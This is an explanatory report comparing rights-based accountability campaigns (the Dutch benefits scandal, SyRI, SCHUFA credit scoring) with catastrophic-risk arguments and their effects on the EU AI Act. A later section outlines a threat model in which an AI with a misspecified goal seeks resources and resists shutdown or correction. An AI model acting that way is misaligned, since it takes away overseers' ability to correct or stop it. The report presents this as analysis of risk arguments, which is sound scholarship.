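# Algorithmic accountability and catastrophic risk: two accounts of AI harm and their effect on the EU AI Act

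## The two communities and the EU AI Act in outline

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others, and places separate duties on companies that develop the most versatile models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages since then.

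Two communities of campaigners and researchers have tried to shape the Act, and they mean different things by AI harm. Rights organisations in Germany and elsewhere in the EU focus mostly on decisions about people, such as when software sorts job applications or selects benefit claimants for investigation. In this accountability framing, AI harms are identifiable wrongs, such as discrimination, for which a company or authority must answer. A largely English-speaking community worries more about very capable systems that escape human control or that someone uses to cause damage on a huge scale. In this catastrophic-risk framing, the harm to prevent is mass-scale or irreversible, and the extreme case is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

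### The organisations

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich, investigates automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is the umbrella body for digital rights groups. Ten organisations from seven EU countries founded it in Berlin in June 2002 and chose Brussels as its seat (EDRi, *European Digital Rights*, 2002 press release). The network now has more than 50 NGOs. EDRi's *Our Network* page lists Germany's Chaos Computer Club and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte as members but not AlgorithmWatch, which does draft joint statements with EDRi.

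Three other groups recur in the history of the Act. The Panoptykon Foundation in Poland monitors surveillance laws and brings strategic lawsuits, chosen for their wider legal effect. Its co-founder Katarzyna Szymielewicz was also vice-president of EDRi from 2012 to 2020, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon*. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) started in Hungary, where it supported the first laws for civil society organisations in Central and Eastern Europe, and moved to The Hague in 2018. In EDRi's *Affiliate in the Spotlight* (2022), ECNL described much of its AI work as involving groups that have no technical background and tend to be scared off by words like "artificial intelligence". Access Now began in 2009 as an emergency team of technologists who helped people get back online during that year's Iranian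 election. It now has more than 130 staff on five continents.

Among the groups focused on catastrophic risk, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the most active in Brussels. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It also runs a widely used website about the AI Act, whose *About us* page gives FLI's purpose as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit in San Francisco, is best known for a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed it, according to the center's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* page, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Future Society advises governments on AI policy. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded it in 2014 and incubated it at the Harvard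 Kennedy School, according to a United Nations University profile. The group's entry on Idealist, a job board for non-profits, is titled *The Future Society*. It offers to help governments with "technological, catastrophic, and political risks from powerful AI" and promises to promote fundamental freedoms.

An organisation's location only partly predicts which community it belongs to. The AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) are American, and both argue from accountability. So do two American members of EDRi, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Access Now is hard to place geographically. The World Economic Forum's *Access Now* page lists its headquarters as the USA, while the organisation has registered offices in Belgium, Costa Rica and the United States.

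The catastrophic-risk community also has a presence in the EU. FLI lobbies the EU from Brussels. The Future Society's director, Nicolas Moes, worked on the drafting of the AI Act and represents Belgium on the committees that write technical standards for AI, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025). Two Dutch entrepreneurs conceived the Centre for Future Generations, which has had its headquarters in Brussels since 2023 and wants public oversight of powerful technologies for the sake of "both present and future generations". "German and EU" and "English-speaking" are therefore shorthand for where each way of thinking is most concentrated.

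The two communities do not always oppose each other. After the Commission published its proposal, 115 organisations signed a statement drafted by EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon, AlgorithmWatch and six other groups, which AlgorithmWatch published as *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*. The signatories included ECNL, from the accountability community, and the Future of Life Institute, from the catastrophic-risk community. They wanted a ban on emotion recognition and on systems that predict crime. They also wanted every organisation using a high-risk system to publish an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, and affected people to have a right to an explanation and to a judicial remedy.

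Co-authorship gives a rough measure of the separation among academics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords to label them as "safety", "ethics" or a mixture, and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. That figure probably makes the divide look sharper than it is, since by the same keyword method 51% of the authors with at least two papers had drawn on both vocabularies. Co-authorship among machine-learning researchers is also only indirect evidence about advocacy groups in Brussels.

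### What a framing is

The usual definition of framing comes from the American communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame something is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. People who frame an issue typically do up to four things: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American journalists during the cold war presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy.

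Entman cited an experiment showing that framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the experimenters described the certain result as 200 people saved, 72% of subjects chose it, but when they described it as 400 people dead, 22% did.

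That experiment changed only the wording. The dispute over AI is closer to the cold-war example, because the two communities start from different events and also disagree about facts, such as how likely people are to lose control of future systems. Calling both positions "framings" does not imply that the dispute is only about words or that either position is right.

| | Accountability framing | Catastrophic-risk framing |
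|---|---|---|
| Problem | Software makes or prepares wrong, discriminatory or opaque decisions about people | Very capable systems escape human control, or people misuse them, with damage on a mass scale |
| Cause | Choices by those who design, buy and use the software, on top of existing inequality | Capabilities that outrun safety research, and competition between developers |
| Moral judgement | Someone has violated a person's rights and must answer for it | Society is neglecting a danger on the level of pandemics and nuclear war |
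| Remedy | Bans, published impact assessments, explanations, access to courts | Safety research, safety standards, international agreements |

AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto* describes automated decision-making (ADM) as a whole process, which begins when someone designs a procedure for gathering data and ends with automatic action on the result. In between, people define the models for interpreting the analysis and for making the decision. Because people make choices at several stages, AlgorithmWatch can hold that the creator of an ADM process is responsible for its results, and that the designer is not its only creator. Unequal power is also among the causes AlgorithmWatch identifies, and its *Vision, Mission & Values* commits the organisation to explaining the power structures behind these processes.

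The Center for AI Safety instead traces AI harm to malicious use, competitive pressure and loss of control. The moral judgement in the table's right-hand column comes from its *About us* page, where it calls AI safety "remarkably neglected". According to Roytburg and Miller, academic safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities. A researcher who accepts the safety diagnosis will want to fix the model, while one who accepts the ethics diagnosis will ask whose interests the objective served and may conclude that nobody should deploy the system.

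Entman added that what a communicator leaves out can guide an audience as much as what they include. None of the nine headline demands in the statement from AlgorithmWatch and its partners concerns loss of control or mass casualties. The main risks that CAIS lists for its introductory course do not include discrimination.

Organisations also vary their framing. In the Future of Life Institute's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session for the effective altruism community, where existential risk is a leading concern, the institute's EU team said its two priorities for Europe were to mitigate "the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" and to regulate autonomous weapons. The institute's AI Act website, which has a general audience, also lists regulating autonomous weapons, but describes the other priority as promoting "the beneficial development of artificial intelligence".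 The difference may reflect the audience or simply the date of writing. Either way, an organisation's public wording is only partial evidence of its concerns.

### How the Act works

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law. Its main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market, and most of its provisions concern what a company must do before it sells or uses an AI system. Rights groups and some academics objected early on that this approach gave too little weight to fundamental rights, the rights in the EU Charter such as non-discrimination, privacy and an effective remedy. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) call the final text a hybrid, still mostly about product safety and standards, but with some provisions, above all the bans, that extend to non-discrimination, data protection and criminal procedure.

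The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Commission counts nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, the untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases, and police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The newest ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

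The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems, whose use could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. It includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates borrowers or examines visa applications, as well as AI safety components in transport networks or surgical robots. Companies must assess the risks of such a system, train it on data good enough to minimise discriminatory outcomes, log its activity and make human oversight possible. Transparency duties apply more widely. Chatbot users should know that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a visible label. The Act adds no new rules for other systems, such as spam filters and video games.

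A model like the one behind ChatGPT does not fit this scheme, because it has no single use by which a regulator could judge its risk. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, its term for models that can do many distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. All providers of these models have transparency and copyright duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly, large-scale risks specific to those models. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

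The two sets of rules can apply to one product. Suppose a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's language model, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire staff. The company behind the model is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system. The supermarket is the deployer (early drafts said "user") and must keep the tool under human oversight while using it. If the tool turns down women more often than equally qualified men, the fault could lie with any of the three.

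Both framings appear in the European Commission's case for the law. To explain why Europe needs rules, the Commission gives the example of a person who cannot find out whether a hiring or benefits decision was unfair, which is almost exactly the accountability framing. On the most advanced models, it writes instead about systemic risks, cybersecurity and testing before release.

### Who decides, and when the rules apply

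The Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position, and the three institutions then agree on a final text in closed negotiations known as a trilogue. The AI Act's trilogue ended with a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council did so in May.

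The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand technical documentation, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office has sole charge of a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both.

| Date | Event |
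|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI |
| 8 December 2023 | The three institutions reach a political deal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models apply |
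| 2 August 2026 | The Act becomes generally applicable, and the AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies |

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the deadline. Rules for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and border control will now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU postponed the rules because technical standards were late and guidance was missing. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before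 August 2025.

The delay affects the two communities' concerns unevenly. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025, though they are narrower than rights groups asked for. The duties that most directly affect everyday decisions about jobs, loans and visas are still a year away, while the AI Office can already fine the developer of a new general-purpose model for failing to assess systemic risks.

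## How German and EU rights groups identify an AI harm

When it launched on 4 May 2016, AlgorithmWatch (2016) referred anyone who wondered why it existed to the ADM Manifesto. The manifesto states that automated decision-making is "never neutral", that its creators are responsible for its results, and that people must be able to understand a system if a democracy is to control it. Much of what German and EU rights groups later asked of the AI Act follows from these three claims.

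Software that ranks benefit claimants by fraud risk cannot be neutral, because someone has to decide how many innocent people the office is willing to investigate for each cheat it catches, and no dataset settles that question. AlgorithmWatch also rejected opacity as an excuse, writing that it "is not a law of nature" that most of these systems are black boxes to the people affected.

In casework, the groups start with a person who has lost a loan, a benefit or a job interview. Investigators ask what data about that person went into the software, what score came out, and how much the score influenced the decision. They then look for the company or authority that built or relied on the system, a law that it broke, and a court or regulator that can order a remedy. This sequence is a reconstruction from the groups' cases, which do not always follow that order.

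The approach draws heavily on journalism. According to Bruns (2025), in *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, AlgorithmWatch's founder Matthias Spielkamp traced it to a report by Nick Diakopoulos that called for journalistic investigation of algorithms. In one early project, 1,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin that ran searches during the 2017 German election campaign and sent AlgorithmWatch the results. Different people saw nearly the same results. The search terms were generic and the volunteers were not very diverse, so the project did not prove the search engine harmless, but it shows that the method does not always find a harm.

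### Why one complaint is rarely enough

An individual complaint can fail to reveal that software wrongly flags one group more often than another. Suppose a welfare office runs fraud-detection software on 10,000 claimants, 2,000 of them foreign nationals. In both groups 2% commit fraud, but the software flags 5% of the innocent citizens and 15% of the innocent foreign nationals.

| Invented figures | Nationals | Foreign nationals | Total |
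|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing fraud | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Innocent | 7,840 | 1,960 | 9,800 |
| Innocent but flagged | 392 | 294 | 686 |
| Share of false accusations | 57% | 43% | 100% |

Foreigners make up a fifth of the claimants but receive 43% of the false accusations. If we generously assume that the software also catches every fraudster, it is right about 9,314 of 10,000 people, or 93%. More than three-quarters of the people it flags, 686 of 886, have still done nothing wrong, but an official who sees only the 93% figure may be satisfied.

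A foreign claimant who receives a letter accusing her of wrongdoing may be able to prove her innocence. To prove discrimination, however, she needs the error rates for foreign and other claimants, which only the office that sent the letter could calculate. Rights groups therefore ask for published impact assessments and public registers as well as individual explanations.

The example assumes equal fraud rates for simplicity. Real offices seldom know the true rates, because an office that checks foreigners more often will find more fraud among them even if they commit it no more often than others. If the true rates did differ, the office could say that part of the gap reflected that difference, and the dispute would then be about how much unequal suspicion the law allows.

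### The Dutch benefits cases

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, who also administer childcare benefits, began using a risk classification model to score benefit applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. The authorities investigated the parents the model flagged and suspended their benefits. The civil servant handling a file could not see what had produced the score.

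Software played a smaller part in what happened next. Officials treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature or a late contribution, as fraud and demanded large sums back at once. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The anti-fraud operation also had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave the authorities a reason to collect even when an accusation was wrong.

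The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. Some lost their homes. The affair became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. The government offered victims a fixed sum, but Amnesty International objected that this ignored individual circumstances and gave no redress for the discrimination.

The evidence does not fully support the common campaign claim that an algorithm ruined families in the scandal. The tens of thousands of people harmed were victims of the whole affair, and Amnesty itself called the model a "small but important" aspect of it. Amnesty did not estimate how many people would have escaped accusation without the model. A better model would have left the repayment rules just as harsh. The Manifesto treats software, rules and officials as one decision process for which the same authority is responsible, so on its view these limits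 do not weaken the case much. But they do make the scandal poor evidence of what fixing an algorithm would achieve.

A year before the cabinet fell, a Dutch court had stopped a different system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication"). SyRI linked records that separate agencies held on people's work, taxes, fines, property, housing and benefits, and produced a list of people worth investigating for fraud. In 19 of the 21 completed projects that had used SyRI or its precursors by 2014, officials had worked through addresses in a chosen neighbourhood. The ministry could keep a report on someone for two years and told that person about it only on request.

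A coalition of civil society groups and two private individuals brought the case, joined by the country's trade union confederation, and won in February 2020. The Hague District Court based the ruling, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), on Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion, and declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

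The court reached this result by examining the law behind SyRI, and did not have to find that the system had wrongly accused a particular person. Rights groups can therefore sometimes identify a harm without an individual victim, as long as they know what the system is for and who operates it.

The harms these groups identify can also come from simple technology. In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*, eleven organisations described SyRI to EU ministers in 2022 as a spreadsheet and a programming script. They opposed a proposal to limit the AI Act to systems with "a certain level of autonomy", which they feared would exclude SyRI. In the accountability framing, a spreadsheet can do as much harm as a neural network if an authority acts on its output, whereas someone who measures danger by capability would pay it little attention.

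Neither Dutch case ended the use of AI to look for benefit fraud. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* lists Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia among the countries whose agencies continued it, with systems that appear to flag some groups disproportionately. In the Netherlands, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026 because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

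### German credit scoring

The best-documented case in Germany concerns SCHUFA, a private company and the country's largest credit agency. It holds data on more than 68 million people. It sells banks, phone companies and retailers a score that predicts whether someone will pay, and for years it kept the formula secret.

In 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, a group that campaigns for open data, tried to work out SCHUFA's scoring formula. Their project, OpenSCHUFA, asked people to request their own SCHUFA records and donate them. More than 30,000 people requested their records and more than 3,000 donated them, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018). Journalists at *Spiegel Online* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the donated records. Some people had poor scores although SCHUFA had no record of any default. SCHUFA had at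 most three pieces of information on almost a quarter of the people in the dataset. Young men often had worse scores, and moving frequently seemed to lower people's scores.

The two groups did not uncover SCHUFA's scoring formula. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* acknowledges that the journalists' sample was in no way representative, and the groups could not tell from the data how much age or sex contributed to a score. The Open Knowledge Foundation nevertheless concluded that a procedure which gives bad scores to people without debts or defaults must be "broken". That does not follow, because a score is a forecast, and someone who has never defaulted can still belong to a group that defaults more often. It is fair to ask whether a lender should judge people by their group, but that is a question about justice, and OpenSCHUFA could not test whether the forecasts were accurate. The more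 solid finding was that SCHUFA still supplied older versions of its scores alongside newer ones. In one case the result differed by up to 10%, so a person's creditworthiness depended partly on which version the bank had bought.

A lawsuit by a woman whom the court papers call OQ got further. She was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

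The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If SCHUFA was right that it made no decision, it owed OQ no explanation under this rule. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score.

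In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Such scoring is now unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the customer's explicit consent or a national law with proper safeguards. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR. The ruling came more than five years after OQ complained to the data protection authority.

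The ruling settled who had to give an explanation, but courts have since argued about how detailed it must be. In February 2025 the CJEU gave further guidance on what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved", in the case of an Austrian woman whose phone company had refused to extend her contract. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) discusses whether this judgment brings real transparency. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had broken the law by failing to explain which factors, and with what weights, produced one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

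In March 2026, SCHUFA replaced roughly 250 data attributes with twelve published criteria and a points scale on which people can check their own score. SCHUFA called the reform voluntary, but Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that other commentators thought the CJEU had made it practically unavoidable. For most people the explanation matters more than the new score, since by SCHUFA's own figures 83% of consumers stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down. Companies may keep using the old scores until the end of 2028, and by March only about a quarter of those that had bought the old industry scores had switched.

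On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases about SCHUFA's duty to explain, and a court in Dresden must now hear them again (n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026)). According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the key question is whether the company that turned the customer away relied decisively on the score. A customer can hardly know this about a bank's internal process. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) explains that the judges strengthened consumers' position on proof, but that SCHUFA does not have to give the four any further information for now.

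The gain came on 20 November 2026, when section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, a new German rule on scoring, took effect. Legislators wrote it to implement the CJEU's ruling. It permits scoring under certain conditions, as an exception to the ban on automated decisions, and Germany's data protection authorities want companies to take the same conditions into account even where the ban does not apply (Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026)). Scores may no longer use age, sex, name, address or account movements, if the headline of Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) is accurate. That would cover most of what the OpenSCHUFA volunteers had suspected eight years earlier, and would cast doubt on one of SCHUFA's twelve new criteria, the consumer's age.

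### The criticality pyramid and the Act's risk tiers

While OpenSCHUFA was collecting reports, the German government appointed a Data Ethics Commission of sixteen members, mostly scholars and data protection officials, with some industry representatives. The commission published 75 recommendations on 23 October 2019. Its co-chair Wendehorst writes in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* that one of its aims was to dispel misconceptions from science fiction about the technology. The commission preferred the term "algorithmic systems", with AI as a subset.

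Its central idea was a "criticality pyramid", which sorts systems into five levels by their potential for harm, with stricter rules for higher levels. The examples below come from AlgorithmWatch's *Germany's data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind*. The last column shows where each example falls in the AI Act.

| Level and potential for harm | Example | German commission's proposal | Place in the AI Act |
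|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low | Drink dispensers | No special rules | No new rules |
| 2: some | Prices that change with demand | Light rules, checks afterwards | No new rules |
| 3: regular or obvious | Prices tailored to the individual | Approval procedure, regular checks | No specific tier |
| 4: considerable | Credit scoring by a near-monopoly | Published factors and weights, live access for inspectors | High-risk |
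| 5: unwarranted | Autonomous weapons | Full or partial ban | Outside the Act, which exempts military systems |

The German commission's scheme and the Act both leave a broad range of systems unregulated, ban the most dangerous uses, and tie a company's duties to the danger of the use. Of the commission's examples, only drink dispensers and credit scoring fall at roughly the same level under the Act. Even for credit scoring, the remedies differ. The commission wanted the factors and their weights made public, whereas the Act's high-risk duties, now postponed, are mainly about risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight.

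The pyramid resembles the Act and could have influenced it. As soon as the Data Ethics Commission published its recommendations, the federation of German consumer organisations turned them into demands on EU legislators (vzbv's *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019)). AlgorithmWatch expected the recommendations to reach Brussels because Ursula von der Leyen, a former German minister and the incoming president of the European Commission, had promised a law on AI. Opponents feared that they would. A policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank close to the technology industry, told Meyer (2019), in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, that EU rules on this model would be a blueprint for failing in the digital economy.

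Those were predictions, and the best evidence from after the EU proposal appeared is a presentation by Wendehorst, a co-chair of the German commission. In this first reaction, Wendehorst said that the drafters had taken many of the commission's points into account, but warned against reading too much into the similar shape and colours of the two risk pyramids. Among the "very important differences", the proposal contained no individual rights and no duty to explain a decision to the person affected, the protections that mattered most to people like OQ. A co-chair has an interest in finding traces of the commission's work, and the presentation cites no draft or official to confirm its influence. Sorting by risk is also a fairly obvious idea for a product-safety law. The resemblance is plain and some influence is likely, but nobody has documented it.

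AlgorithmWatch questioned the pyramid itself, asking how anyone would sort thousands of existing systems into levels when several might fall between them. It also foresaw that companies might escape a partial ban by adding a human who approves whatever the software recommends. SCHUFA defended itself in a similar way, saying that its customers made the decisions.

### The demands of November 2021

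EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and their partners responded to the EU proposal with a joint statement, now titled *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). The version of 30 November 2021 has 114 signatories, and others signed later. Apart from the bans and the right to an explanation, most of its nine goals address obstacles like those the Dutch parents and OQ had faced.

The proposed Act put most duties on providers. The signatories replied that a provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do, so they wanted users to carry out the impact assessments before switching a system on. Users would also have to record each deployment, its purpose and the assessment results in a public database, so that outsiders could find out who was using which system, and on whom. The signatories also wanted organisations as well as individuals to be able to complain to a regulator,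 and a complaint to trigger an investigation. Letting organisations complain would suit cases like SyRI, in which a coalition acts for people who may not know they are on a list.

The signatories objected that the Act left political questions, such as how much bias is acceptable, to private standards bodies dominated by industry, and asked legislators to decide those questions themselves. They considered the planned staffing of national regulators, one to 25 posts per country, clearly insufficient. They also wanted the Act to cover the EU's own large databases and to require accessibility for disabled people and disclosure of the energy and resources that AI systems consume.

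The groups' first goal was a more flexible approach to risk. The European Commission had sorted systems into tiers in advance, which the signatories called "dysfunctional" because a system's danger also depends on where and how people use it. They asked for a way to add to the lists of banned practices and high-risk areas.

### Where the method strains

The same argument limits the groups' own method, which starts from an affected person and works toward a remedy. If the danger depends on the use, there is little to investigate before a use exists. When a company releases a general-purpose language model, no one has yet used it to refuse a loan, so there is no score to explain and no claimant to represent. The firm that will later build a hiring tool on the model may not exist yet.

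Rights groups can reply in part that the developer has already made choices, for instance about training data, that can disadvantage people in many later products. Under the Manifesto, the creator is also responsible for results even when others share the blame. This establishes responsibility in principle, but a regulator still wouldn't know what to look for on the day of release or which of the many possible uses to examine first.

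Investigators can also pick a use themselves. Before the 2024 German state elections, AlgorithmWatch and its partners systematically asked several chatbots about the vote and checked the quality of the answers. Microsoft's Copilot soon began to refuse most such questions, apparently as a result, according to Bruns. So the method works on general-purpose AI, at least when someone can guess a harmful use and test for it, but here the product was already available to the public.

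The harder problem is that this method identifies a harm only after it has happened. SCHUFA could rewrite its formula after the courts had ruled, and the Dutch state could at least pay compensation, but both remedies require that the damage is limited and that someone is left to claim. AlgorithmWatch addressed the opposing view in a 2025 paper on longtermism, the position that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. But a method that depends on finding a wronged person is of little use against irreversible harm, and a regulator who takes such harm seriously needs other evidence before the model is released.

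## How catastrophic-risk groups identify an AI harm

Catastrophic-risk groups work in the opposite direction from the investigators in the Dutch and German cases. They start with an outcome that nobody could repair, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, and describe how AI could lead to it. They then estimate how likely that path is and ask what developers or governments should do beforehand. They don't wait for a victim to complain, because the first catastrophe could have billions of victims.

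### Two paths to a catastrophe

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), most scenarios follow one of two paths. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute in Brussels.) On one path, people cause the disaster with AI's help, deliberately or by accident. A model with expert knowledge of biology or computer security could let a small group attempt what only specialists can do now. In one experiment, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system and obtained a list of thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Someone would still have to make and spread an agent to use it as a weapon.

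On the other path, nobody intends the disaster. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so it ends up with a somewhat different goal.
2. Almost any goal gives the system reason to stay in operation, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged.
3. Its abilities come to exceed those of people, perhaps quickly if AI systems improve themselves.
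4. People notice that something is wrong and try to switch it off or change its goal, and it acts to stop them.
5. It succeeds.

Researchers have seen the first step on a small scale. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The case for the later steps relies much more on reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet.

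The catastrophe requires all five steps. If each step has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59%. If each has a 60% chance, the chance of all five is about 8%. Two people can therefore both think every step is more likely than not, yet give probabilities for the catastrophe that differ by a factor of about seven.

Published estimates often skip most of these steps. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human-level AI by 2120 at 50% and the chance that it would then lead to an existential catastrophe at 20%, and multiplies the two to get 10%. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley report both figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* and use Ord's in a cost-benefit analysis.

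### The sum for people alive today

Economists compare an unlikely disaster with a certain loss by multiplying the number of deaths the disaster would cause by its probability. A 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive comes to 8 million expected deaths. This figure is an average of two possible outcomes, everyone dying and no one dying, weighted by their probabilities. It can be used to value precautions. A precaution that cut the probability from 0.1% to 0.09% would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

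Shulman and Thornley argue that governments need only count people alive today when they assess catastrophic risk. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% chance of one within a century and a 1.85% chance within a decade. On these figures, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

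They then estimate that a package of precautions, mostly against pandemics, would cost less than $400 billion, and assume that it would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the benefit heavily because it comes later. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive.

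AI safety research and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same assumptions, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Although that reduction seems small, nobody can measure whether a research programme has achieved it.

### What future generations add

The longtermist version of the argument owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

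| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved, living people only | Expected lives saved, with Bostrom's future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |

Both versions support action in the first row, but they lead to different conclusions in the second. A government might pay a fair amount to save 80 people, but it ought to accept enormous sacrifices to save 100 million, even though those sacrifices would change the probability by far too little for anyone to detect.

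Bostrom drew from this a practical rule called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral ends. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to succeed in politics, but they think the argument would justify too much. A government that followed it consistently would cut pensions and medical care to fund tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it.

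Other critics dispute the calculation itself. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates are inflated. AlgorithmWatch raises its own objections. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects maxipok even for people who give the far future overwhelming weight, arguing that other ways of improving the future can be worth as much.

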